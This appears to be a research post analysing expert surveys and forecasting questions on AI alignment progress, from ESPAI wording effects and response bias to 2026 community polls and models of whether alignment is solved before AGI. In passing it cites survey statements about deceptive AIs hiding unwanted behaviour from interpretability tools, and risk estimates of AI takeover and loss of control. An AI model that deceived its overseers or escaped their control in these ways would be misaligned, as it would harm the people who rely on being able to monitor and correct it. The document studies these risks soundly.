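Grace doesn't think "5%" in ESPAI also stands for something much smaller. She argues in the FAQ that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy version of a tiny chance. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave somewhat higher numbers than those who had not, whereas she would expect more thought to lower the numbers if they were badly inflated.

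Grace's argument about rounding assumes that respondents have a number in mind before they answer. Many may have only a feeling, such as "very unlikely but possible", and look for a figure to match it. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% seems low, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 seems enormous next to 1 in 300,000. This would explain the institute's result even if nobody rounded. Grace makes a stronger case when she says that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that machine-learning researchers may be less susceptible to it.

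The choice of scale would probably affect alignment forecasts most when they cover the near future. Someone who thinks a solution by next year is almost impossible might write 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10,000 when asked for odds. It should matter less for someone who thinks there is about an even chance of a solution by 2050.

Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023 AI Impacts added research on bias in AI models to the examples of "AI safety research" that half of the respondents saw. Both halves gave similar answers about how much priority such research should get. Someone could easily have guessed otherwise, which is a good reason to test wordings instead of relying on intuition about which ones matter.

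### The people who did not answer

When Grace (2024) announced the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. This objection is serious because 85% of the invited authors did not respond.

As precautions, AI Impacts had described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress and had sent authors at least four reminders. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked up public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common, but most such characteristics had no clear connection with forecasts.

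The best evidence in the FAQ is about how interested respondents were in the subject. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little had a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as the median for all respondents. AI safety enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced that median, but they could have raised the average, since the people who had thought most about the subject had a median of 9%.

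Grace also defends the response rate as normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but would predict about 10% for a survey with over 20,000 invitations. By that standard 15% doesn't seem unusually low, but a normal rate can still leave a large bias. There is little direct evidence about why people declined. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, and only about a dozen used it. Two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

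Some of the alignment results depend more than others on the authors who did not respond. Among respondents, 57% rated the problem harder than others in AI. If 48% of non-respondents would have said the same, the figure for all invited authors would be just under half, so an ordinary difference between the two groups could remove the majority. For most invited authors to consider the problem *easier* than others, about 57% of non-respondents would have to think so, compared with 13% of respondents. It is therefore reasonably safe to say that few machine-learning researchers consider alignment an easy problem, but the share who consider it especially hard is much less certain.

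### What a question about alignment progress would need

ESPAI already contains a direct question about progress, but it concerns capabilities. Respondents name the area of AI in which they have worked longest, say how long they have worked there, and estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it has covered in that time. At a constant pace, an area that covered 20% of the distance in five years would need another 20 years. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years.

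An alignment version of this question would avoid the comparison with other problems that spoils the hardness question. It would need a clear end point, such as Carlsmith's standard of safely using the main abilities of superintelligent agents without losing control. Respondents would also need to say whether they expect progress to continue at the same pace, because the last tenth of the distance could take longer than the rest.

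Another question worth copying is one that AI Impacts introduced in 2023. It asked 912 respondents how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% put the chance below 40%, and only 20% put it above 60%. The question has a date, a named class of systems and a partial definition of success, so events can prove the forecasts wrong. But checking them will require a way to establish a system's true reasons, which is an unsolved research problem.

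A good survey would randomly assign respondents to different forms of such questions. Some would give years and others probabilities, and some would answer in percentages and others in odds. The organisers should publish the results for each form as well as the combined figure. In 2023, that would have meant reporting 2040 and 2057 alongside the combined 2047.

Survey organisers could also test for consistency. One group of respondents might forecast a full solution to alignment, while another forecasts something that any full solution would require, such as a reliable way to detect deception. The requirement must be at least as likely as the solution. If the forecasts reverse that order, as they did with loss of control, the organisers will know that respondents are reacting to the description.

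Surveying the same people with the same wording each time matters most for measuring the pace of research. Suppose a good year for alignment brings the expected date of a solution two years closer. If one wave asked for years and the next for probabilities, an effect of question format as large as the 17-year gap in ESPAI would hide that change.

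## Two polls from 2026 and the choice of respondents

Different groups can answer the same question differently. In July 2023 the pollster YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, about 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results and notes that the surveys also differed in timing and context, so the difference between voters and students may not explain the whole gap.

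Nobody keeps a register of alignment experts, so the organisers of two polls in 2026 had to decide whom to ask. One group polled the guests of a small conference. The other polled a panel of 14 people, and then anyone who wanted to vote online. Critics objected to both choices, and both groups of organisers accepted part of the criticism.

### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security for people who lead work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers acknowledged that asking for consent had added a second selection effect to that of the guest list.

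The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopted it. The median respondent thought this 50% likely by 2033, with the middle half between 2031 and 2036.

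The machine-learning authors in the 2023 ESPAI survey gave a median of 5% for a similar catastrophe, and their combined forecast for the automation of every occupation was 2116. The choice of respondents explains only part of the contrast. The Summit's question about catastrophe does not specify a cause, and one respondent wrote that most of his probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The Summit's definition of AGI also excludes the hardest tenth of jobs to automate, and more than two years of rapid AI progress separate the surveys.

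Selection probably explains much of the rest. People who expect AGI in a hundred years have little reason to make a career of AI safety, let alone become leaders in the field. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present systems may call themselves AI ethicists and never attend such a conference. Without these two groups, the average shifts towards earlier AGI dates and higher risk estimates, and experts look more united than they are.

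The February answers may already be out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November, the community's most extreme fears had moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years.

### What the Summit answers imply about alignment

The survey did not ask how alignment research was going, but the organisers' summary of attendees' memos for the Summit lists this as one of the main disputes. Some attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks). Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults would threaten humanity's survival in more capable models. Attendees also disagreed about whether handing alignment research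 to AI systems was a real strategy. Nobody counted how many attendees held each position.

The answers about resources do not supply the missing count. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that should get significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%, or about 9 of the 58 people who answered. If everybody had picked three fields at random, each field would have got about 21%. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States.

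This could mean that alignment research is going well enough to need no extra help, or so badly that only politics can prevent a disaster. The answers also have more ordinary explanations. Attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money, and someone who considers technical research the most important work may leave it off their list because it already gets a large share.

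The 25% figure is no better as a measure of alignment progress. Two attendees could both answer 25% while holding very different views of alignment research. One might give alignment an even chance of failing and expect governments to stop the dangerous systems in half of those cases. The other might believe alignment is nearly solved but fear that a dictator will use obedient AI to stay in power forever, which she counts as disempowerment. Respondents' comments suggest that they did define disempowerment differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even with no humans left.

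### The objection to the guest list

One reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the cluster's central figures, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field agree on. He guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. His main example was the survey's clearest result, that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had argued for that.

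The organisers accepted that they had selected heavily for one outlook, which they thought fair for an event about existential risk. They disputed the influence of the memos. They had highlighted some at the start, but soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes. Memos favouring more work on human takeover did well, while some of the highlighted memos did not. The organisers also thought that many attendees had answered before reading most of the memos, though they didn't have full data on this.

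This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the memos changed people's minds, and the organisers could strengthen it by comparing early answers with late ones. But it doesn't address the objection about who was invited. If attendees already agreed with the memos when they arrived, we would expect them to vote for those memos.

Another reader listed five groups that a survey of AI safety leaders might be expected to cover: the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its pessimism about alignment; the Pause AI movement; academic machine learning; people who study political risks and interactions among many AI systems; and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The reader cared less about numbers than about whether each group's sharpest critics of the consensus had attended. Choosing respondents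 that way would be good for collecting arguments, but it would make the averages harder to interpret, because rare opinions would have more weight in the sample than in the field.

### The CaML polls

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, including animals and any AI that can suffer. In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) put seven statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. At the end of July, CaML followed with 15 more in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. It had already privately put 14 of these to its panel, which included the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Jeff Sebo and Cameron Berg, who ran AE Studio's 2024 survey. The public cast 1,444 votes in the July round, about 96 per statement. Everyone rated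 the statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

One statement was that people working on AI s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) are making good progress and that their research is on track. Only 3 of 73 voters agreed, none of them strongly, and the average was −2.0. The panel also disagreed on balance. This statement is closer to a question about progress than anything in the Summit survey, but it covers a small specialism, and a voter could reject it while believing that alignment research as a whole was going well. It also combines two claims that AE Studio had kept separate, so voters could not express the view that progress was good if they doubted that the work would be finished in time.

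CaML also asked whether, at the margin, s-risk work in AI is more important than work on existential risk. The public leaned against (−1.2) and the panel leaned in favour (+1.2).

Howie Lempel, a reader, pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, that another focused on astronomical suffering, and that at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He thought nobody would say that close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on such things. CaML had mentioned the panel's interests in a caveat near the end of its write-up, which Lempel found too weak and too late. The group called the criticism fair but defended including panellists who had thought deeply about the subject. Its write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum now introduces the panellists as mostly s-risk focused, but the copy it posted on LessWrong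 lacks those words.

The panel's average is also uncertain because it comes from only 14 people. The standard deviation of their answers was 3.2, the highest for any statement, which gives the average a standard error of 3.2/√14, or about 0.86. So +1.2 is 1.4 standard errors from zero. Replacing two panellists who answered +5 with two who answered −5 would lower the average by 20/14, or about 1.4 points, and make it negative. The 2.4-point gap between the panel and the public is harder to explain by chance. It would be about 2.6 standard errors even if the public's answers varied as much as they did on its most divisive statement.

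Part of the difference may still come from wording, because CaML added clarifications after the panel had given feedback. The public saw a note explaining that the statement was about where to spend the next dollar, rather than which area matters more overall. The panellists may have answered without seeing it.

The make-up of the panel explains less about the responses to a statement closer to mainstream alignment research, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Of the public voters, 84% agreed. The panel was split, with an average of +0.4, and one panellist thought that hiding would be a serious problem only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI a great deal of influence over training. Critics could object that the public voters are amateurs who have absorbed the community's pessimism, or that few of the panellists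 work on interpretability, and either objection may be right.

### Voters who answered different questions

The public voters had trouble with the wording. In a comment on the July poll by Brazilek and colleagues, Vasco Grilo wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions. He could imagine AGI having already arrived or never arriving. He asked whether "benchmarks will become useless" meant 90% of benchmarks or 99.9%, and recommended clarifying each statement until a forecasting platform would accept it. Jonah Woodward, one of the organisers, replied that extra precision could make the polls less accessible. Another voter said he changed one answer considerably after learning from a comment what the organisers meant.

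One voter explained his answer on s-risk progress by saying that the field invests too little in preventing extreme concentrations of power. Another replied that this is an s-risk only if the resulting society is worse than death. Even if the two had chosen the same number, they would have been rating progress on different problems.

The scale also caused confusion. CaML told voters that their percentage of agreement was their credence, or how probable they thought the statement was. A voter who gives a statement a 30% chance might therefore enter "30% agree", which counts as mild support. Yet in a reply under the June poll, Brazilek and colleagues had said that someone who thought a statement was probably false should enter something like "30% disagree". Nobody knows how many people made this mistake, but some of the averages are so close to zero that a few such votes could change their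 sign.

In June, Dawn Drescher, who later sat on the panel, noted that people interested in decision theory mean something far more demanding by "AI alignment" than people who want an AI that acts like a well-intentioned person. The organisers answered that they had deliberately left "robust alignment" vague so that voters could bring in their own views of how hard alignment is. Vague wording makes a poll quicker to take, but averaging the answers mixes disagreements about AI with disagreements about what the words mean.

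### Polls of wider groups

Two media polls from autumn 2026 drew on broader groups of researchers, but neither asked how alignment research was going. In October the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 37.9% named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% named structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% named misaligned AI. About 22% thought AGI already existed, under a definition that required only intellectual tasks. At the Summit, the earliest date anyone gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2027.

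Alliancy's French report *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that just over four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, so the median was below 10%. At least three quarters of the Summit respondents answered 14% or more to their version of the question. The two questions weren't about exactly the same event, but the difference in samples probably explains much of the gap.

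The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Gothenburg university put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and another group said too little is known to estimate it. An average of the numbers would leave out that last group, although "nobody knows" is a substantive answer. It would be at least as reasonable an answer to a question about alignment progress.

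Even in a poll with a wide sample, the choice of question affects the result. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?". Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they broadly are not. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, like the median ESPAI respondent, and still worry more about something she considers nearly certain, such as disinformation.

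### How the mix of respondents sets the average

Suppose a field consists of two camps, which rate the statement "Alignment research is on track" on CaML's scale. Sceptics average −2 and optimists average +1. If sceptics make up a share *s* of the sample, the overall average is

−2*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 − 3*s*.

A sample with 70% sceptics gives −1.1, and the organiser reports that experts doubt the field is on track. A sample with 30% sceptics gives +0.1, and the organiser reports that experts are evenly balanced or mildly hopeful. The results differ because the proportion of sceptics differs, not because anyone holds a different opinion. Recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't correct this, since 10,000 respondents in the wrong proportions would still give about +0.1, with a smaller margin of error.

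Something similar happened in the Summit survey. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents averaged −0.14 on whether the community should put more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. If five more guests had answered "much more", the average would have been positive. The organisers were right to report the two groups separately, because the split is far more informative than the overall average.

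CaML could do the same with its panel. If the seven panellists whom Lempel identified averaged +3 on the s-risk statement and the other seven averaged −0.6, the overall average would be the reported +1.2. A reader who thinks that suffering-focused researchers make up a tenth of the field could then reweight the two groups and get −0.24. The figures would be rough with only seven people in each group, but readers could see how each group affected the result.

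That calculation is a simple case of reweighting. In the two-camp example, an organiser who knows that sceptics make up 70% of the field but only 30% of the sample can count each sceptic 70/30 ≈ 2.33 times and each optimist 30/70 ≈ 0.43 times. This restores the average of −1.1 but makes the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, 100 respondents weighted this way give about as much precision as 57 unweighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the sceptics who replied resemble those who didn't, and it can't correct for a camp from which nobody replied.

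Above all, the organiser has to know the 70% figure. National pollsters can take the proportions of men, women and age groups from a census. There is no census of alignment researchers, and the obvious way to learn how many are sceptics is to run a survey.

### Who belongs on the list

Organisers can avoid some of this by starting from a sampling frame, a stated list of the people who could be chosen. AI Impacts does this for ESPAI, but AE Studio did not.

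*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* could be a starting point for a list of researchers to poll. The reviewers went through every alignment paper on a large preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, and organised about 800 links by research agenda. Their stated scope is technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. An organiser could invite everyone who wrote the listed work, or a random sample of them, and report the response rate for each agenda. Such a list would still miss company researchers who publish little, and the reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry.

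Searching papers for the word "alignment" would be a quicker way to choose respondents, but a worse one. Jha and colleagues cite papers that use it for getting a vision model to describe images accurately, while many researchers who study AI's effects on society don't use the word at all. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition to philosophers concerned with existential risk, and notes that subfields which share terms such as "alignment" often differ in motivation and scope. A scholar who studies biased hiring software counts as an alignment expert if the survey is about AI's effects on society, but probably doesn't if it is about keeping control of superintelligence. A threshold for time spent, such as the five hours a week that AE Studio required in its survey of effective altruists, can't settle who counts, because it doesn't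 measure what people are working towards.

Jha and colleagues propose that conferences and pools of peer reviewers should each serve one conception of alignment. Survey organisers could likewise draw up a separate list of respondents for each conception, ask each group about progress on its own goal, and publish no combined figure. This would stop them from averaging answers about different subjects.

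It wouldn't account for how people enter and leave a field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, shows that this problem is hard to avoid even for someone who tries. The interviewer picked 17 experts partly for the diversity of their opinions and backgrounds. But nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the interviewees criticised it, and everyone he approached already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence. People who never found that idea convincing mostly don't become alignment researchers. Some who come to think alignment is nearly solved also leave, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job, so a list of current alignment researchers would omit some of the most optimistic people who know the work well.

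## Asking when alignment will be solved, and what an extra year is worth

Surveys often ask when AGI will arrive, but almost nobody has asked a group of experts when alignment will be solved. *Safety timelines* (2022), by the research group Apart Research, describes an attempt by fourteen people who met in London in the summer of 2022 to discuss AI safety. They first drew their AGI forecasts on a whiteboard, and the combined forecast was close to the Metaculus estimate. Very few of them had ever considered when alignment would be solved. The few who gave a timeline "ended at" 2037, fifteen years away, which Apart found remarkably hopeful.

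This is thin evidence. Apart doesn't say how many people answered, and they had just seen one another's AGI forecasts, which may have influenced their answers. "Ended at" could mean that they settled on 2037 or that 2037 was their latest date, though Apart treats it as the median. The respondents had no agreed definition of a solution. Apart calls the definition a very open question and tentatively suggests letting a panel of 15 experts judge.

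### From two dates to a probability

Apart estimated how likely alignment was to be solved before AGI arrived. It represented the solution date as a normal distribution with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years, which puts about a two-thirds chance on the years from 2027 to 2047. For the AGI date, it used Metaculus's forecast for a weak form of AGI. It then drew random pairs of dates, one from each distribution, and found that the solution came first in 58.7% of them.

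Nobody at the meeting seems to have supplied the standard deviation, and a footnote says the curve is only for illustration. The curve implies about a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting.

If both dates follow normal distributions, a formula can replace the random draws. Let *s* be the mean date of the solution and *a* the mean date of AGI, with standard deviations σ*s* and σ*a*. Let ρ be the correlation between the two dates, which is positive if a later AGI date tends to go with a later solution. The gap between the dates (AGI minus solution) then has a mean of *a* − *s* and a variance of σ*s*² + σ*a*² − 2ρσ*s*σ*a*. The solution comes first when the gap is positive, so its probability is

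Φ( (*a* − *s*) / √(σ*s*² + σ*a*² − 2ρσ*s*σ*a*) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose the solution is centred on 2037 and AGI on 2040, both with standard deviations of 10 years and no correlation. The formula gives a probability of Φ(3/14.14), or 58.4%, that the solution comes first, close to Apart's figure. If a government delays AGI by a year without affecting the solution date, the gap grows from 3 years to 4 and the probability rises by 2.7 percentage points, to 61.1%.

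The table varies the assumptions but keeps AGI centred on 2040.

| Mean solution date | Standard deviation of each date | Correlation | Chance the solution comes first | Gain from one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 10 years | 0 | 58.4% | 2.7 points |
| 2037 | 10 years | 0.5 | 61.8% | 3.8 points |
| 2037 | 5 years | 0 | 66.4% | 5.0 points |
| 2037 | 20 years | 0 | 54.2% | 1.4 points |
| 2060 | 10 years | 0 | 7.9% | 1.1 points |
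| 2060 | 10 years | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.6 points |

An extra year changes the outcome only if researchers would otherwise solve alignment less than a year too late. This is most likely when they are expected to finish at about the time the solution is needed, so a year is worth less to someone who expects them to finish decades early or decades late. If the date they finish and the date the solution is needed are positively correlated, the gap between them is more predictable. An extra year is then worth more when the two dates are expected to be close, and less when alignment is expected to be solved far too late.

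### Where the dates could come from

The date of AGI has been studied more than the date alignment will be solved, but estimates of it still change quickly. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a contest essay from April 2022, records that the median forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2037 while the essay was being written. If the solution date is still centred on 2037 and both dates have standard deviations of 10 years, that revision lowers the chance of a solution before AGI from 66% to 50%.

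The solution date is much less certain. According to the same essay, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 10% chance that people would solve the control problem, which includes alignment, before AGI. With an AGI date of 2037 and the same standard deviations, this implies a solution date centred on about 2055, eighteen years after the date on the whiteboard.

No later survey appears to have asked alignment researchers for a date. The closest thing is one writer's estimate in *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026). He has followed the field since 2009, and his gut feeling is that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% without the more routine parts. He hopes for at least five years before AGI. The field has been growing by roughly 20% a year, so he expects its total output to be about two and a half times as large in five years, which would make the work 25% or 50% complete. If growth rose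 to 50% a year, he thinks the total would be four times as large, which would still not be enough to finish the work.

His numbers imply a completion date, though he doesn't name one. At 20% annual growth, cumulative work takes about 12.6 years to grow tenfold and 8.8 years to grow fivefold, so researchers would finish around 2039 or 2035, respectively. He would probably consider those dates too early, since he expects the final stage to involve a lot of slow, painstaking work.

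His comparisons with other projects give a wide range for how much work alignment could need. With help from chatbots, he estimates that people have spent between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years on AI safety, with a central figure of about 10,000. He puts steam-engine safety at 15,000–30,000 person-years and the rocketry that led to the Apollo Moon landings at about 3.5 million. At 20% growth, the field would reach the middle of the steam-engine range around 2030 and the Apollo figure around 2058. He thinks alignment lies somewhere between the two. Under the formula, that range includes nearly every outcome from solving alignment with time to spare to having no realistic chance of solving it in time.

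A reader of *Safety timelines* suggested starting from a base rate instead, by collecting old research grants, such as those from the American defence research agency DARPA, for problems resembling parts of alignment and seeing how long the work took. Apart replied that it was already looking at how long mathematicians take to solve problems. This would base the date on observed data, but choosing comparable problems would bring back much of the disagreement about difficulty.

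### Dates that depend on each other

Another reader objected that Apart had drawn the two dates independently, which the reader thought was very unlikely to be realistic. Apart agreed that the dates could affect each other in many ways, and said this was one reason it had offered the calculation only as an illustration.

People in the discussion gave several reasons why the dates of AGI and an alignment solution would be positively correlated. More advanced AI could help researchers with alignment, so early AGI would tend to go with an early solution. New ways of thinking about AGI could inspire new approaches to alignment, and progress on alignment could directly help companies build AGI. Someone also pointed out that an AI takeover would leave people less able to solve alignment, but that doesn't change the 58.7%, because AGI would already have come first.

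The correlation could also be negative, for example if a boom in AI brings AGI closer while drawing researchers away from alignment. With a correlation of −0.5, the extra year in the main example is worth 2.3 points.

A survey could estimate the correlation indirectly by asking respondents for two solution dates, one assuming AGI arrives in 2035 and the other assuming it arrives in 2045. If the AGI date and the solution date have equal standard deviations, a respondent whose solution date is five years later in the second case implies a correlation of 0.5.

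Even a good estimate of the correlation wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of a deliberate delay. Suppose researchers can make progress on alignment only by experimenting on advanced models, and a government delays AGI by slowing the development of all models. The alignment solution will then come later too. If each year of delay to AGI sets the solution back by half a year, the gain in the main example falls from 2.7 points to 1.4. If it sets the solution back by a full year, there is no gain. But a government could instead let researchers keep using existing models and move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety. If that brought the solution forward by a year, the gain would be 5.4 points.

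The difference is even larger when AI systems are expected to do most of the alignment research, because a delay might hold up those systems. Experts disagree about how far people could trust AI systems to do this research. A question about an extra year therefore needs to specify what would be paused and what would continue.

### No finishing line, or no finish

The formula also assumes that alignment will be solved on a particular date. *How hard a problem is alignment* compares alignment to nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers add precautions and fix weaknesses until the remaining danger is acceptable. If that comparison is right, alignment may not go from unsolved to solved at any one moment, and an expert's date will depend partly on how much danger she will accept.

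Other experts might reject the request for a date. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an answer that depends on whether people can recover from mistakes. According to the page, humanity would probably align superintelligence if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on the wrong theory, even with three hundred years, if it had no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter. The argument is that science usually corrects its errors when observations contradict them, as Galileo's telescope observations did for the belief that the Sun circles the Earth, but a wrong theory of how to align superintelligence might kill everyone before they could correct it.

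How convincing this is depends largely on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. A survey respondent who holds this view can't answer with a year, and if the organiser discards the answer, the average will be too optimistic. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody ever finds a solution, and the dates in the main example apply only to the other 70%. The chance of a solution before AGI drops from 58.4% to 40.9%, and the gain from an extra year drops from 2.7 percentage points to 1.9. An organiser who wants to use the formula should ask separately for the chance that nobody ever finds a solution.

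### Asking about the risk instead

Asking how much the risk of disaster depends on when AGI arrives avoids having to ask when alignment will be solved. In a first attempt, Apart averaged published risk estimates from 24 people and got 28.7%. It then reduced this figure according to the chance that researchers would have solved alignment by each year, assuming that a solution works 90% of the time. By its estimate, the risk would be about 15.8% if AGI arrived in 2037 and 7.0% if it arrived in 2047, so each year of delay in that decade lowers the risk by about 0.9 percentage points on average.

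That calculation probably counts alignment progress twice, as Apart partly acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 60% without a solution and zero with one, and gives a solution a 50% chance. Her overall estimate is 30%. Halving it again because alignment might be solved would give 15%, which is lower than the risk she believes in. The estimates also depended on their context. The researcher Rohin Shah complained that the 30% Apart attributed to him referred to one very specific scenario for training AI by debate, and said his figure for the broader case might be about 10%.

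The forecaster Eli Lifland asked the question more directly in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), where he invited readers to estimate the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in various periods. Four of the answers show how much people differed.

| Forecaster | AGI in 2025–2030 | AGI in 2030–2040 | AGI in 2040–2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% |
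| Eli Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% |
| Katja Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% |

Between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk falls by about 1.8 percentage points a year and Grace's by about 0.2. The proportional falls are much closer, at 44% for Kokotajlo and a third for Grace. Lifland's estimate falls by only a sixth. He thought time mattered most in futures where people solve alignment mainly through hard technical work. The thread didn't define AGI, so some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what AGI is.

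These answers are about a world in which AGI happens to come late, which is different from one in which somebody delays it. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* lists reasons to expect less takeover risk if AGI comes later. Some, such as more years of research and a larger safety field, would also apply to a deliberate delay. But if AGI comes late because AI is hard to improve, AI will probably also improve more slowly once it can do its own research, which gives people longer to react. A law that postpones AGI wouldn't make AI harder to improve.

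Forethought also says a delay could do harm, because current models gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, while later AI might learn mainly by trial and error and be harder to align. Forethought still judges takeover risk to be lower overall if AGI comes later.

Differences in political will also make it hard to isolate the value of extra time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under a plan with ten years of extra time, and at 75% with almost no safety effort. The first plan also includes strong international cooperation and heavy investment in safety, so the 68-point difference does not measure the value of the ten years alone.

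The largest figure for a single year comes from the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which starts from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. The first is that if development continued at full speed, there would be a 75% risk of losing control of AI during the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The second is that the risk would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

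Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. His model adds up the monthly hazard into a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% risk corresponds to *H* = 1.386. If each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a year of research leaves about 36% of the original hazard, or 0.493. Hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a 40% risk.

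On these numbers the year is worth 35 percentage points, about thirteen times as much as in the main example with two dates. The comparison is loose because one figure is a chance of solving alignment and the other a chance of catastrophe. More importantly, the 35 points depend on Gan's starting judgments. He says that he is working out what they imply, and that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If the full-speed risk were still 75% but research were half as productive, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57%. If research were twice as productive, the risk would be about 17%. If it achieved nothing, waiting would raise the risk to just under 76%.

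The value of an extra year also depends on when it comes. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. A pause just before those 3 months could let researchers work with stronger models and perhaps learn more per month, but it would not reduce the danger from the first 15 months.

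## Forecasting questions on whether alignment will be solved

Few experts have named a date by which alignment will be solved, so most dated predictions come from forecasting platforms. Users of Metaculus and Manifold have written several questions on the subject, with forecasts ranging from 1% to 52%. Much of that range arises because the questions use different events as proxies for a solution, and some of those events are far more likely than others.

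| Question | What settles it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People solve the control problem before "weak" AGI (Metaculus) | Which of two events comes first | 1% (December 2024) |
| OpenAI announces by June 2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment (Metaculus) | A company's announcement | 1% (June 2026) |
| OpenAI states that it doesn't know how to align superintelligence (Manifold) | A company's statement | 24% (February 2025) |
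| One user believes by 2028 that current AIs are aligned (Manifold) | That user's opinion | 33% (January 2025) |
| Most AI researchers believe alignment is solved, if AI doesn't take off before 2030 (Manifold) | Researchers' opinions | 34% (April 2025) |
| The same, if AI doesn't take off before 2050 (Manifold) | Researchers' opinions | 52% (April 2025) |
| Share of alignment experts in a 2029 survey who call current techniques sufficient (Metaculus) | A survey | 19.8% of the experts (June 2026) |

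### A race between two dates

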